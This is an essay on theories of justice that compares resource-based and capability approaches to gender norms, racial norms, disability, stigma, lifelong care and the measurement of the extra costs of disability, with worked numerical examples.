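Dworkin's theory covers personal and external resources, but some advantages are neither, such as a man's not being expected to stay at home with a sick child. Pierik and Robeyns (2007), in *Resources versus Capabilities*, use the term "social endowments" for such advantages, which a society attaches to being male or white. They argue that Dworkin's theory leaves these out and so cannot be used to judge the social structures that produce them. Dworkin's insurance scheme could at most pay women for living under a norm, without changing the norm. Pierik and Robeyns also object to his heavy reliance on an ideal starting point, in which castaways bid for the island as if none of them came from a society where women did the housework.

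*Capabilities, resources, and systematic injustice* (2005) defends Dworkin's theory, arguing that it can identify structural inequalities between men and women that Sen's cannot. The argument relies on Dworkin's principle of independence, a separate principle against systematic prejudice. For example, white bidders at an auction might join together to buy a whole district and keep Black families out. The bidding could satisfy the envy test as far as money is concerned, but Dworkin would forbid the arrangement.

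The bidders act out of contempt, though people who expect mothers to stay at home need not feel any. A follower of Dworkin could extend the principle to cover such expectations, and that may well be the best option. But the extended principle would condemn the division of labour even where everyone's resources were equal, so the objection to that division would no longer come from the measure.

### Norms that no law enforces

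Race provides a harder test than housework, because some racial norms do not cost their victims time or money. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and theories of justice*, an extract from Robeyns's book, gives the example of a society that disapproves of love between people of different races. Suppose that the law lets everyone marry whom they like, that a tenth of the population is Black, and that people shun mixed couples. The norm is the same for both groups. But a Black person who gives in to it loses nine tenths of her possible partners, while a white person loses one tenth. (Virginia defended its legal ban on interracial marriage by arguing that it punished both partners alike, and the United States Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1967.)

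It is hard to say what resource the norm distributes unequally. Partners are not goods that a society shares out, and nobody has a claim of justice to another person's love. Income and legal rights are equal in this case. The best candidate on Rawls's list is the social bases of self-respect, but he describes these as features of institutions, and here institutions treat everybody alike. A resource theorist could widen the category to include neighbours' attitudes, but she could hardly find out which attitudes matter without asking what they prevent people from doing. A capability theorist can say directly that people in mixed couples are less able to live openly with the person they love, and that this burden falls mostly on the minority.

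Pogge suggests a different solution, which is to keep the measure and change what justice requires of institutions. Suppose that 20 of a country's 100 jobs are very badly paid, and that half of its workers are women. In one arrangement ten women and ten men do the bad jobs, and in another 20 women do them. The pattern of shares is identical, so a theorist who looks only at the pattern must regard the two as equally just, whether the shares consist of income or capabilities. Anyone who objects to the second arrangement has to care who holds which share, and Pogge thinks that most theorists, Sen included, would on reflection agree that this matters. He points out that such arrangements often result from culture rather than unfair laws. Theorists could therefore require a just society to change the customs responsible or soften their effects. Rawls's position is less clear, since his principle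 of fair opportunity mentions only the class into which people are born.

Capability theorists face their own difficulty because norms shape what people want as well as what they can do. In *Critiques and Debates*, a chapter of her 2017 book, Robeyns imagines two equally able girls in a country with free schooling. One has parents with degrees, while the other grows up among people who care little about study and so never wants to continue with it. At six, both have the same capability set. A theorist who looks only at their options, without an account of how upbringing limits choice, will treat the second girl's leaving school early as her own choice.

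In a 2003 article quoted in Pomona College's notes, Robeyns argues that unequal achievements between groups can serve as a proxy for unequal capabilities. One person may leave work because she prefers to, but if mothers leave in large numbers and fathers hardly ever do, their options probably differ. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because women may on average care more about raising children, and that preference may or may not result from unfair pressure. Robeyns also found that women in Western societies do better than men on a few dimensions. If close relationships and time with one's children count as valuable, fathers also lose something when mothers are expected to be the ones who leave work.

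Governments guided by either view would adopt many of the same policies. They would punish harassment, forbid employers and landlords to discriminate, divide property fairly after divorce and pay for nurseries. Neither government could order people to befriend a mixed couple or make a husband cook. The views are more likely to differ over what to do when formal opportunities are equal but results are unequal. Suppose a government gives each couple a year of paid leave to divide as they wish, and mothers take 95 per cent of it. A resource theorist who looks only at the offer will see nothing to correct, because both parents had the same one. A capability theorist has a reason to investigate, and perhaps to reserve some of the leave for fathers. Okin could support the same reform because mothers who take long leave lose pay and promotion.

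A government can know that women lack an option without knowing who is keeping it from them. Mariano Capistrano (2024), in *Between Structure and Agency*, notes that capability scholars themselves acknowledge having done less to analyse the social processes behind an injustice than to describe its effects on people. Robeyns adds that governments need not be the only or even the main ones to act. Some governments cause the injustice, and neighbours, employers and women's own organisations may be better able to change customs that no law created.

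## Deafness and ugliness: whether compensation ranks people

Strangers may avoid a man with a disfigured face, and a deaf woman may lose a job because her manager won't write things down. A capability theorist can count both as worse off than their neighbours, since they are less able to work or to go out without shame. Pogge objects that helping people on these grounds requires a society to declare officially that nature has made some of its members inferior to others. He thinks a society that compares only people's shares of goods never has to do this.

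### Anderson's letters

Anderson, a capability theorist, had made a similar objection before Pogge. In a 1999 article on the point of equality, she attacked Dworkin, Cohen, Arneson and others who would compensate people for bad luck but not for bad choices, and whom she called luck egalitarians. She imagined a State Equality Board that sent out compensation cheques with letters explaining why. Disabled people would read that their defects made their lives less worth living than normal ones, and that the able were sending money to make up the difference. The untalented would read that hardly anyone wanted what they could produce. The ugly and awkward would read that nobody wanted to befriend or marry them, but that they could console themselves with what the money would buy.

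Anderson thought such a theory insulting even if the government never gave its reasons, because the theory rests on pity. Compassion is a response to someone's suffering, while pity involves judging her inferior to oneself. People helped out of pity have to claim that help as inferiors, when they ought to be able to claim it as equals.

In her own theory, democratic equality, citizens owe one another the capabilities they need to escape oppression and take part in society as equals. This covers shops, buses, schools and jobs as well as voting, but not skill at cards, because nobody's standing as a citizen depends on it. The theory does not require equal levels of every capability. A wheelchair user must be able to get into city hall, but it does not matter if this takes her a minute longer than it takes others. A deaf man has a claim to be able to follow public business, but not to compensation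 for missing the pleasures of music.

Anderson would rather change norms about appearance than change people to fit them. If people shun everyone who has a certain birth defect, the injustice lies in the shunning, and offering surgery suggests that the problem lies in the person. But a liberal government has limited power over whom people avoid, and she allowed that paying for plastic surgery might sometimes be the better option.

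### The claimant's whole endowment

Pogge distinguishes two ways of seeing natural differences. We see eye colour "horizontally", regarding green eyes as neither better nor worse than brown ones, but we see memory "vertically", because we think a good memory is better than a bad one. He thinks vertical judgements about single traits do little harm as long as people still see one another as different overall, not as better or worse. Someone might gladly swap memories with a friend but would hesitate to swap all their traits.

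He argues that compensating people for their natural endowments undermines this attitude. Suppose a deaf woman claims extra resources because nature has treated her badly. Her deafness alone does not justify the claim, because the people who would have to pay have limitations too, such as a poor memory or a tendency to melancholy. She must show that her deafness outweighs all their limitations, and therefore that she is worse endowed than they are overall.

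Compensating people for differences in their natural traits would require a common scale. Pogge asks how anyone could weigh extra hair against musical talent, acne against melancholy, or a perfect memory against perfect teeth. People's answers usually favour the traits they have, so musicians rate music highly and athletes rate athletic ability highly. He thinks health may be an exception, since sick people tend to value it more than healthy people do. Sen's partial rankings do not solve the problem, because a government that pays compensation has to know how much to give each person.

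Pogge's hardest case is Stephen Hawking, a physicist with extraordinary gifts whom motor neurone disease left almost completely paralysed. Pogge doubts that we can say Hawking was worse endowed than most people, or that justice required taxing able-bodied labourers and clerks to bring his mobility closer to theirs.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs proposed a test that needs no scale. A person has a claim to compensation only if there is someone else whose whole set of traits everybody would prefer to hers. But many deaf people belong to communities with their own sign languages, and most of them do not prefer any hearing person's abilities to their own. Van Parijs accepted that, if so, deaf people have no claim to special help. Anderson objected that this uses deaf people's contentment to excuse others for excluding them.

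Even if we had a scale, Pogge argues, using it officially would do harm. Capability theorists want the deaf woman to be able to claim help without shame, but her claim would rest on the premise that she is inferior. An official declaration that deaf people are worse endowed would also make it easier to argue for aborting deaf fetuses or refusing deaf couples fertility treatment. Some Deaf couples, by contrast, have asked for help in conceiving deaf children.

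He gives medical rationing as another example. Health economists often measure a treatment by the years of life it adds, and count a year with a disability as less than a full year. Suppose they count a year of a deaf person's life as 0.8 of a full year. An operation that would give either of two patients ten more years then scores 8 for the deaf patient and 10 for the hearing one. The hearing patient gets priority, although deafness has nothing to do with the operation.

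Pogge then criticises Anderson's own view with a letter like hers. She wants the state to provide free wheelchairs because people who cannot walk would otherwise function as less than equal citizens. He imagines her "State Equal Citizenship Bureau" writing to "Dear Naturally Disfavored" to explain that they need special benefits to count as equal citizens because of their inferior endowments. He recognises that her list of capabilities is short and that she opposes compensating for natural differences above her threshold. But below it she relies, as Sen does, on differences in what people can do with their resources. Rawls also wrote of people "favored by nature", but officials never need to identify them to apply his index of primary goods.

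### Streets built for the sighted

Pogge does not conclude that deaf and blind people must put up with things as they are. He distinguishes three complaints that someone might make about a society, all of which our deaf woman could make:

- Its institutions discriminate against her. Her town may hold public hearings without an interpreter, for example, even if no rule mentions deafness.
- The surrounding culture discriminates against her, and institutions do too little about it. Employers may assume that deaf people are slow.
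- Nature has given her less than others, and society has not compensated her for it.

He thinks resource theorists and capability theorists can both accept complaints of the first two kinds, although cultural discrimination is hard to remedy. Institutions should reduce its worst effects and weaken the prejudice behind it, but avoid burdening people who had no part in it. The two camps disagree only about compensation.

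The first complaint covers many cases. If traffic signals are visible but not audible, Pogge would have society tell blind people that it has organised its streets for others and will make up for this by giving them free guide dogs. That message would be more like an apology than a judgement about their blindness.

The philosopher Anita Silvers suggested a test for this kind of bias, which Anderson adopted. The test is to imagine that nearly everyone has the impairment and ask how society would then arrange things. Something similar happened on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where inherited deafness was common for more than two centuries. The anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce found that hearing islanders also grew up using sign language, and that deaf people took a full part in the island's life. Deaf people on the mainland had the same impairment but were far more isolated.

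For Pogge, help is a matter of justice only insofar as it corrects the bias. If the signals are audible as well as visible, he says, justice may not require guide dogs, although blind people may still get about less well than others. A dog would also steer its owner round a fallen branch, but nobody designed the branch, so a blind man who wants a dog for that reason is asking for compensation. Pogge would have to justify providing it by appeal to humanity or solidarity instead of justice.

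This weakens his conclusion that only the resource-based view avoids stigma altogether. The man would receive his dog because his condition moved others, and he could not claim it as his due. Many disabled people resent this kind of help. A resource theorist can avoid ranking people in such cases only by denying them a claim of justice, and then the help they receive looks more like charity than anything Anderson proposes does.

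### What makes a traffic light unfair

Ilse Oosterlaken complained in 2013 that Pogge ridicules capability theorists by suggesting that they would compensate people for every natural difference, even their type of hair. They have no reason to do so, because a trait matters to them only if it reduces what a person can do, and that depends on her surroundings as well as her body. A bald man whose neighbours don't care about hair has lost no capability that a theory of justice need consider. Oosterlaken also points out that a capability theorist need not respond to a shortfall by handing out resources, as Pogge implies, but could instead make traffic signals audible for blind people, for example.

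Oosterlaken's second reply is that Pogge himself relies on capabilities. A traffic light is the same physical object for everybody, and a blind man is as free as anyone to stand next to it. To say that it serves him worse, we have to describe the good as something like safety in crossing the road. That safety depends on both him and the street, so it is what capability theorists call a capability.

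As with custom and climate, Pogge answers that he considers what people need only when choosing which resources to count. He also accepts evidence about capabilities as a sign that something has gone wrong. If many people above the poverty line are malnourished, for example, the line may be too low. But in the traffic example, he uses what blind people can do to decide whether they have received equal treatment. That is very close to measuring their capabilities, even if he does it for a group and not for each person.

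Anderson argues in *Measuring Justice* that this is the right level of sensitivity. Parking spaces for disabled drivers are wider than usual to leave room for unfolding a wheelchair beside the car. She thinks a resource theorist cannot explain a driver's claim to one by designing an "unbiased" space and adding it to a standard package for everyone. Cara Nine replies in a review of the book that a resource theorist could standardise the car park instead, with most spaces narrow and a few wide. This is a good answer for common needs, but Nine accepts that standard packages will never be as sensitive to individuals as a capability measure.

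Either way, someone has to decide who may use the wide spaces. Governments usually issue permits to people who cannot walk far. The official has to establish whether the applicant can walk far, but not whether she has a good memory or is worse endowed than other drivers. Some people may still dislike applying, and Pogge's scheme for guide dogs would have the same drawback.

Lorella Terzi, writing on disability in *Measuring Justice*, finds Sen's measure more promising than primary goods and, to some extent, more just. She grants that a primary-goods measure takes account of disabilities with social causes, but finds it less satisfactory for those with natural causes. The distinction between social and natural causes also bears on stigma. Suppose a dangerous medicine made one child deaf and another inherited her deafness. A government that recognised only the first child's claim, as Pogge's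 view allows, would have to investigate why each child cannot hear, whereas a capability theorist needs to know only what they need to learn and talk with others.

### Disability as difference

British disability activists in the 1970s distinguished impairment, such as being unable to walk, from disability, which they regarded as the exclusion society adds. This "social model" supports much of what Pogge says about institutions. Critics of the model, including the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, point out that pain and fatigue would trouble some disabled people in any society.

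In *The Minority Body* (2016), Elizabeth Barnes argues instead that physical disability is a "mere difference", meaning that, like being gay, it does not by itself make a person better or worse off overall. She relies heavily on what disabled people report about their own lives. She accepts that a disability can be bad in some respects, and that some of its drawbacks might remain in a society without prejudice. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu object that if deafness were a mere difference, it would be hard to explain why it is wrong to deafen a hearing child. Barnes answers that the change itself would burden the child, who would have to adapt to a new way of living, and that we should not interfere so drastically with another person's body in any case.

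Barnes rejects the official ranking that Pogge fears, but her distinction between being worse off in one respect and being worse off overall also gives capability theorists a possible reply to him. A deaf woman can think, without contradiction, that her life is as good as anyone's and that she cannot follow the town's public hearings.

### A claim about one capability

Pogge's argument depends on a step from one limitation to a judgment about a person's whole endowment, and a claim limited to one capability doesn't need that step. A doctor sets a broken leg without first asking whether the patient has perfect teeth. Similarly, the deaf woman can ask for an interpreter because she cannot take part in the hearing without one. Her neighbour's poor memory does not cancel her claim. If it keeps him from following the hearing, he has a claim of his own, perhaps to written minutes. Neither has to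 show that they are worse off than the other overall.

Pogge could reply that a labourer with few gifts might ask why he should be taxed to help Hawking, who was luckier in so many ways. But the tax system can take account of that, since a famous professor with a high income would normally pay more tax than the labourer. Hawking's claim to a ramp or a speech synthesiser did not depend on his being unfortunate. A brilliant child has as strong a claim as any other child to learn to read, and nobody thinks that teaching her marks her as inferior.

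Only some capability theorists can give this reply. Anderson can, because she asks whether people can do certain specific things, and so can Nussbaum, because she sets a separate threshold for each capability. A theorist who wants to equalise people's capabilities overall cannot, because she has to combine the whole list into one judgement about each person. Pogge's objection applies fully to such a theorist, and his questions about teeth and melancholy are fair.

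Theorists who use separate thresholds still have to set priorities. If a town can afford an interpreter or a ramp but not both, someone must decide which need is more urgent. That decision ranks needs rather than people, but the medical example shows how easily officials can start ranking people, by giving a lower value to every year of a disabled person's life.

Whether deaf people fall short also depends on how the theorist describes the capability. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses. If that means hearing, every deaf person falls short, including those who have no wish to hear. If the capability is communicating with other people, a deaf person can have it with the help of an interpreter or a neighbour who signs, and any shortfall is partly due to other people being unable to sign. The second description is better for Deaf people. It is less adequate for a man who lost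 his hearing at sixty and misses his wife's voice, although he could still ask for a hearing aid to talk with her.

Ugliness remains the most awkward case, because the capability to appear in public without shame depends directly on other people's opinion. An official who certifies that a man's face keeps him from going out comes close to endorsing the opinion of those who avoid him. Pogge's own classification provides a better reason for helping, since the man suffers from cultural discrimination, which Pogge recognises as a ground for complaint. The state could therefore offer surgery as redress for the way others treat him and let him decide whether to ask for it. Anderson prefers to address the cause, and in *Measuring Justice* she proposes ways to reduce stigma generally, such as school lessons that undermine stereotypes and public programmes that bring different groups together. These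 take years to have any effect, and the man needs help sooner.

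## A daughter who needs lifelong care: how much justice can demand

A town can help a deaf woman follow its public hearings by hiring an interpreter, but no such measure would make Sesha Kittay independent. Her mother, the philosopher Eva Kittay, describes her at 33 in *Equality, Dignity and Disability*. Sesha has cerebral palsy and severe cognitive disabilities, and cannot speak, walk unaided, or feed, wash or dress herself. She is sociable and affectionate, and loves music and playing in water. Nussbaum (2004) adds in *Beyond the Social Contract* that when Sesha is ill, she cannot tell anyone where it hurts.

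Sesha had recently moved into a group home when its director saw a carer wheel her out of the bathroom, wrapped in a towel, through a corridor where male residents might see her. The director thought this offended Sesha's dignity and had the staff move her bedroom to a former equipment room further back. Kittay agreed, but wondered what made it an offence if Sesha may not have felt it. Arguments for equal dignity usually start from a capacity for reason or choice. They cover a writer who uses a wheelchair, but Sesha may not have that capacity. Kittay concludes that equal dignity cannot depend on what a person can do. In *Love's Labor* (1999), she had appealed instead to the fact that everyone is "some mother's child".

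Sesha's case is difficult for both sides. Rawls's theory starts from citizens who can cooperate. Capability theorists can easily explain why she should have help, but have trouble explaining how much is enough.

### Citizens who cannot cooperate

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls listed what society owes people outside the normal range of abilities among the questions on which his theory might fail. The reason might be that political justice does not cover everything, or that it covers this case and his theory is wrong about it. He left the choice open until someone had examined the case.

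Nussbaum chose the second explanation. She objects that Rawls ranks social positions by income and wealth, conceives of citizens mainly as reasoners, and accepts David Hume's view that questions of justice arise among people of roughly equal power who can all gain by cooperating. She traces this last view to the social contract tradition, in which the people who choose the principles are also the people they choose them for. Someone like Sesha then comes into the theory as an afterthought. The philosopher David Gauthier, who derives morality from bargaining among self-interested people, wrote that some disabled people need services worth more than anything they could produce, and that nobody wants to face the issue.

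Samuel Freeman, a leading interpreter of Rawls, replied to Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* in a 2006 review. Lister (2010) sets out his main points in *Justice and Reciprocity*. The people in the original position are self-interested only because Rawls designed the thought experiment that way, and citizens who use it to think about justice are not bargaining. Rawls used "mutual advantage" to mean that everyone gains compared with a fair starting point, not compared with having no society. He also held that the capacity for a sense of justice is sufficient for being owed justice, but did not hold that it is necessary. Freeman argues that once the basic principles are in place, legislators could use Dworkin's insurance test to decide how much help to give.

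The test could support generous care. Suppose one person in 2,000 needs care like Sesha's, which costs $200,000 a year. Insurance against needing it would cost each person $100 a year, and most people would surely pay that. So Freeman shows that Rawls's theory differs from Gauthier's and allows for care like Sesha's. But Lister thinks such additions look ad hoc if the basic principles apply only to people who cooperate fully, because the additions come from our conviction that disabled people have claims rather than from the theory.

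Lister's own solution is to reinterpret reciprocity as sharing fairly in order to recognise one another as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to recognise others as equals, but being unable to contribute shows no disrespect, so Sesha's inability to work does not weaken her claim. Other contractarians change the contract. Wong, in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, argues that it would be irrational for the parties to exclude the interests of people with severe cognitive disabilities. Cynthia Stark, in an abstract on PhilArchive, proposes dropping the assumption of full cooperation when the parties decide on a social minimum. People who do not know whether they will be able to work have a strong reason to want a good minimum. These proposals are real improvements, but their proponents concede part of Nussbaum's complaint by changing the assumption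 she criticised.

### An ample threshold

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum holds that justice requires society to bring every citizen up to a threshold in each of ten central capabilities. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, quote her description of these capabilities as "ways of realizing a life with human dignity" and report that she wants the threshold to be ample. Kant connected dignity with reason and separated it from our animal nature, whereas Nussbaum follows Aristotle in treating reason as one part of the life of a needy, social animal. On this view, needing care is part of human dignity, so Sesha doesn't have to show that she can reason to have a claim.

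Nussbaum uses the same list for Sesha as for everyone else, partly to emphasise that Sesha is an equal citizen. She does not add care as an eleventh item, because good care contributes to all ten. The new bedroom, for example, protected Sesha's bodily privacy and her standing among the other residents, and trips to the park let her play and enjoy nature. Nussbaum also applies the list to carers, who are mostly women and often unpaid. She cites a 1998 estimate that nearly one American household in four was caring for a relative or friend over fifty, so extreme dependence is common.

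Nussbaum's list of capabilities is easier to apply to Sesha than the threshold is. Nussbaum accepts that people like Sesha may never function at the level others reach, and she regards this as a tragedy. But if no amount of help can bring Sesha up to the threshold, the threshold gives a government no way to judge when it has done enough.

The threshold gives little guidance for other citizens either. *Nussbaum's political liberalism* reports that she thinks each nation should set its own threshold in light of its history and traditions, and that every nation currently falls short. Nussbaum (2014) compares this to writing a constitution, in which people commit themselves to a good state of affairs they have not yet achieved. That is a reasonable way to use a list of rights, but a country that falls short for many people still has to decide whom to help first and how much to spend on each.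 *Respecting Human Dignity* (2009) objects that Nussbaum does not satisfy the liberal principle of justification, under which a state should justify its principles to the people who must live under them.

### Spending without a limit

Pogge cites Kittay's account when he discusses adults who could not meet their own basic needs even in the most favourable surroundings. He thinks justice entitles them to resources equivalent to other people's, such as vaccinations and perhaps education, but not to more. He still calls it morally imperative for a moderately affluent society to feed, bathe, clothe and shelter them, and to look after them in a dignified way. Jonathan Quong similarly bases the claims of severely disabled people on a natural duty to help those in distress, which he thinks a state may enforce.

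On Pogge's view, Sesha, like the hungry islander, cannot demand this help as a matter of justice. He argues that the capability approach is worse, because its supporters cannot limit what they demand. Whether they adopt equality, priority to the worst off, or a threshold, he says, they must keep spending as long as more money can raise the lowest level of capability.

Suppose Nora needs lifelong care in a town with 10,000 other residents. Her capability score is 2 out of 10, everyone else's is 8, and the threshold is 5. Spending $100,000 a year on her costs each of the others $10 and lowers their combined scores by 0.2 points. The first $100,000 raises Nora's score by 1 point, and each further $100,000 adds half as much as the last.

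| Spending on Nora | Gain | Nora's score |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Second $100,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Third $100,000 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 0.125 | 3.875 |
| Fifth $100,000 | 0.0625 | 3.9375 |

Each payment raises Nora's score, though it never reaches 4. An egalitarian has to keep paying because each payment narrows the gap, someone who gives absolute priority to the worst off because Nora remains worst off, and a threshold theorist because Nora is still below 5. None of them may stop until taxes have made somebody else's claim as urgent as hers. A threshold theorist who tried only to maximise the number of people above the threshold would spend nothing on Nora, because she can never reach it.

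A rule that weighs the size of gains avoids this. If the town compares the points Nora gains with the points other people lose, it will pay for the first three steps and refuse the fourth, which takes 0.2 points from other people and gives Nora only 0.125. If the town counts gains to people below the threshold double, the fourth step's gain counts as 0.25, so the town will pay for that step too and stop before the fifth. Stein's (2009) utilitarian critique of Nussbaum represents the version of this approach that gives no extra weight to the badly off.

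But such a rule guarantees Nora nothing. Suppose the town could instead spend its first $100,000 on smoother footpaths, which would raise each of the 10,000 other residents' scores by 0.0003. Nobody would notice so small a gain, but together the gains add up to 3 points, while Nora's first step counts as only 2 even when doubled. The town would therefore build the footpaths and leave her without care. Nussbaum uses a threshold to prevent this kind of trade. Pogge himself criticises the United Nations' Human Development Index for a similar fault. Because the index uses a country's average literacy rate, a government that wants a better score has a reason to teach the people who learn most easily and neglect those with learning disabilities.

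Kelleher adds that even a rule that weighs gains can be very demanding. If a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, that is also true of recipients in other countries. Nora's town might then have to send most of its money abroad, where it would do more good. The rule limits what the town spends on any one person, but not how much its taxpayers must pay in total.

### Exact amounts and partial rankings

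Pogge also complains that capability theorists are not precise enough. He thinks a workable standard of justice would have to specify which capabilities count, how to measure each, and how much weight each should have, and that theorists would also need to agree on how to value a person's endowments as a whole. Measurement alone is hard in the case of Kittay's daughter, Sesha. Kittay writes that Sesha's carers can only guess at much of what she understands. Pogge also asks who will pay. Nussbaum has written that we can establish people's entitlements before we say in detail who has the duties, and that institutions can then share the burden fairly. Kelleher thinks this assumes what Nussbaum has to prove, that there is a fair way to make people pay for everything on her list of capabilities.

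According to Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Sen uses neither a threshold nor a specific list. He argues that people can often agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose Ines scores 8 for getting about and 7 for communicating, Omar scores 3 and 8, and Lena scores 7 and 3. Everyone agrees that getting about should count for between a third and two thirds of the total. The table shows their combined scores.

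| Weight on getting about | Ines | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 7.3 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| One half | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Two thirds | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

Ines is better off than Lena whatever the weights, because she scores higher on both capabilities. Omar communicates better than Ines, but Ines still ranks above him under any weights in the agreed range. Omar and Lena cannot be ranked, because Omar is ahead if getting about counts for half and Lena is ahead if it counts for two thirds.

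Pogge accepts that all this is true but thinks it unhelpful, because taxes and benefits need exact amounts. Suppose a government has $30,000 to divide between Omar and Lena in proportion to how far each falls below Ines. If getting about counts for a third, Omar falls 1 point short and receives $7,500, while Lena falls 3 points short and receives $22,500. If it counts for two thirds, Omar falls 3 points short and receives $18,000, while Lena falls 2 points short and receives $12,000. Agreeing that Ines is better off than Omar does not settle what he should receive, because the gap between them varies from 1 point to 3 depending on how much getting about counts.

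This is a good objection to the claim that partial rankings are enough to run a welfare system, but they can still help to run one. In the example, giving Omar less than $7,500 or more than $18,000 would be wrong under every reasonable weighting, and legislators could choose a figure in between by voting, as they do for pensions. Rawls also left lawmakers to decide how to divide money between medical care and cash. Sen sometimes says that the weights are a matter for public discussion. Pogge agrees, but says Sen could still propose some for the public to discuss. Without a proposal, citizens do not know what range of weights counts as reasonable.

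### What contributors can be asked to give

The rule that limited what the islander could ask of his companions may also limit what others must spend on lifelong care. Kelleher finds this rule in Sen's work on human rights and calls it supply-side sufficientarianism because it sets how much concern other people must show. He calls Nussbaum's threshold a demand-side view because it starts from what the recipient lacks.

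Under this rule, the town's duty to Nora depends on how much it can reasonably require its residents to contribute. If that is $30 a year each, she receives $300,000 worth of care and her score rises to 3.75. If the cost of care doubles, the town may provide less without treating her unjustly, and if the town grows richer, it may owe her more. It cannot refuse her care in order to build footpaths that nobody would notice, because that would show too little concern for her.

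Kelleher thinks this brings Sen and Pogge close together. Both allow that some people may still have serious needs after a society has done everything justice requires, and that there may then be further moral reasons to help them. Pogge also admits in a footnote that his objection about unlimited cost applies only to equality, priority, thresholds and combinations of them, and that some other rule might strike a better balance. Their main remaining difference is that Pogge thinks a shortfall in capability as such is irrelevant to justice, while Sen gives no reason to ignore it. If justice can require a limited response to Sesha's needs, the fear of unlimited cost is no longer a reason to deny her a claim.

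Pogge can still argue that people acquire claims by contributing to what a society produces. Sesha, like a child too ill to help make the flute, will never contribute in this way. Pogge allows her an equal share of resources, which he does not derive from anything she produces. If all further claims of justice depend on contribution, she has no claim to anything beyond that share.

American education law suggests how courts might enforce a limited claim. In *Mills v. Board of Education* (1972), a federal court ruled that public schools in Washington, D.C. could not exclude disabled children on the grounds that they were expensive to teach. If money was short, the shortage must not fall more heavily on them than on other children. Congress later gave disabled children nationwide an enforceable right to suitable public education, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held that schools did not have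 to maximise each child's potential. These children can therefore demand an education as their due even though the law does not require every feasible effort, which is a counterexample to the idea that only unlimited duties can give people rights.

Kelleher's own example of a capability that calls for this kind of concern is educated autonomy, the ability to think for oneself about public affairs. He argues that citizens have power over one another through the laws they support, so they should care whether others can take part in making those laws. This argument does not apply to Sesha, who will never take part. Kelleher says that each capability needs its own justification, and hers would have to come from something like Kittay's or Nussbaum's account of dignity.

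His proposal must also count everyone who contributes, not only taxpayers. If the state pays for 40 hours of care a week, someone else, usually a mother, must cover the other 128. A limit on what society can reasonably ask of people has to protect her as well as the taxpayers, and that may be a reason to spend more public money on Sesha.

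## The extra cost of disability: measuring what equal income leaves unequal

Sesha Kittay's care costs a great deal. The cost of a milder disability is harder to see, because much of the extra spending is on things that everyone buys, such as heating for someone who is at home all day or taxis for someone who cannot use the bus. Since the 1980s economists have tried to estimate how much more income a disabled person needs to live as well as other people. If Sen is right that disability makes it harder to convert income into living well, these estimates should be well above zero.

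### Two handicaps

In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen distinguishes two ways in which disability makes people poorer. The "earning handicap" is that disabled people earn less, and the "conversion handicap" is that they get less from whatever income they have. Suppose a woman who loses the use of her legs moves from a job that pays £500 a week to one that pays £400, and then spends £80 a week on taxis and help at home. Her earning handicap is £100 a week. Her conversion handicap is at least £80 a week, and more if she still can't get to all the places she used to. A comparison of incomes would count only the £100.

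*Estimating the additional income needed to address higher deprivation levels of children*, by the New Zealand campaign group CPAG, reports that children in New Zealand who live with a disabled person suffer material hardship at three times the rate of other children. Raw comparisons like this one don't show whether the gap comes from low wages, high costs or both.

The economist Wiebke Kuklys (2004), in *A Monetary Approach to Capability Measurement of the Disabled*, set out assumptions under which a person's capability equals household income adjusted for need, and then estimated the adjustment for Britain. Sen quotes results from her doctoral thesis, which became the book *Amartya Sen's Capability Approach* (2005). In the whole population, 17.9 per cent of people lived in families below the poverty line. Among people in families with a disabled member, the share was 23.1 per cent before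 adjusting for the extra income they needed and 47.4 per cent after.

Sen describes the last figure as nearly 20 points above the population's rate, and attributes a quarter of the gap to the earning handicap and three quarters to the conversion handicap. But the gap between 47.4 and 17.9 per cent is 29.5 points, so one of the numbers must be wrong. A rate of 37.4 per cent would fit the rest of his account. With either figure, most of the disadvantage comes from the conversion handicap.

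### The standard-of-living method

In a 1985 British survey of nearly 10,000 disabled adults, the most severely disabled reported spending about £21 a week extra on a regular basis because of their disability, in 2001 prices. Zaidi and Burchardt (2003), in *Comparing incomes when needs differ*, give two reasons to distrust such answers. People find it hard to say what their heating would cost if they were not disabled. They also report what they spend, not what they would spend if they had the money, and many disabled people are poor.

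Richard Berthoud and two colleagues proposed a different method in 1993. They compared the living standards of households with the same income, some with a disabled member and some without. Using survey data from 1985, they estimated the extra cost for the most severely disabled people at about £54 a week in 2001 prices.

Researchers who use the method first give each household a score, S, for its standard of living. The score may depend on whether the household owns a car, has savings, or can afford a holiday. They then estimate how the score varies with income, Y, and with disability, D, which is 1 if the household has a disabled member and 0 otherwise:

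S = a·ln(Y) + b·D

The number a measures how fast the score rises with income. Because income enters as a logarithm, ln(Y), an extra pound raises a poor household's score more than a rich one's. The number b is negative if disabled households score lower than others on the same income. Full versions also allow for age, region, housing and the number of children.

To match a non-disabled household with income Y, a disabled household needs a higher income, Y′, that makes up for b:

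a·ln(Y′) + b = a·ln(Y), so Y′/Y = e^(−b/a)

The extra income needed, as a share of Y, is therefore e^(−b/a) − 1. If a is 0.5 and b is −0.1, then −b/a is 0.2, and the disabled household needs 22 per cent more. It would need about £611 a week to live as well as a non-disabled household does on £500. Conversely, a disabled household with £500 a week lives as well as a non-disabled one on about £409, 18 per cent less.

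Most published studies report −b/a itself, which would be 20 per cent here. This shortcut makes little difference when costs are low, but matters considerably in several of the studies below.

### Britain in the 1990s

Zaidi and Burchardt (2005) used a British survey of about 25,000 households from 1996–97. Their main indicator was whether a household had any savings. They measured disability on a scale that runs up to about 22. Someone who cannot recognise a friend across the road scores 1.5, and someone deaf enough to find strangers very hard to understand scores 6.

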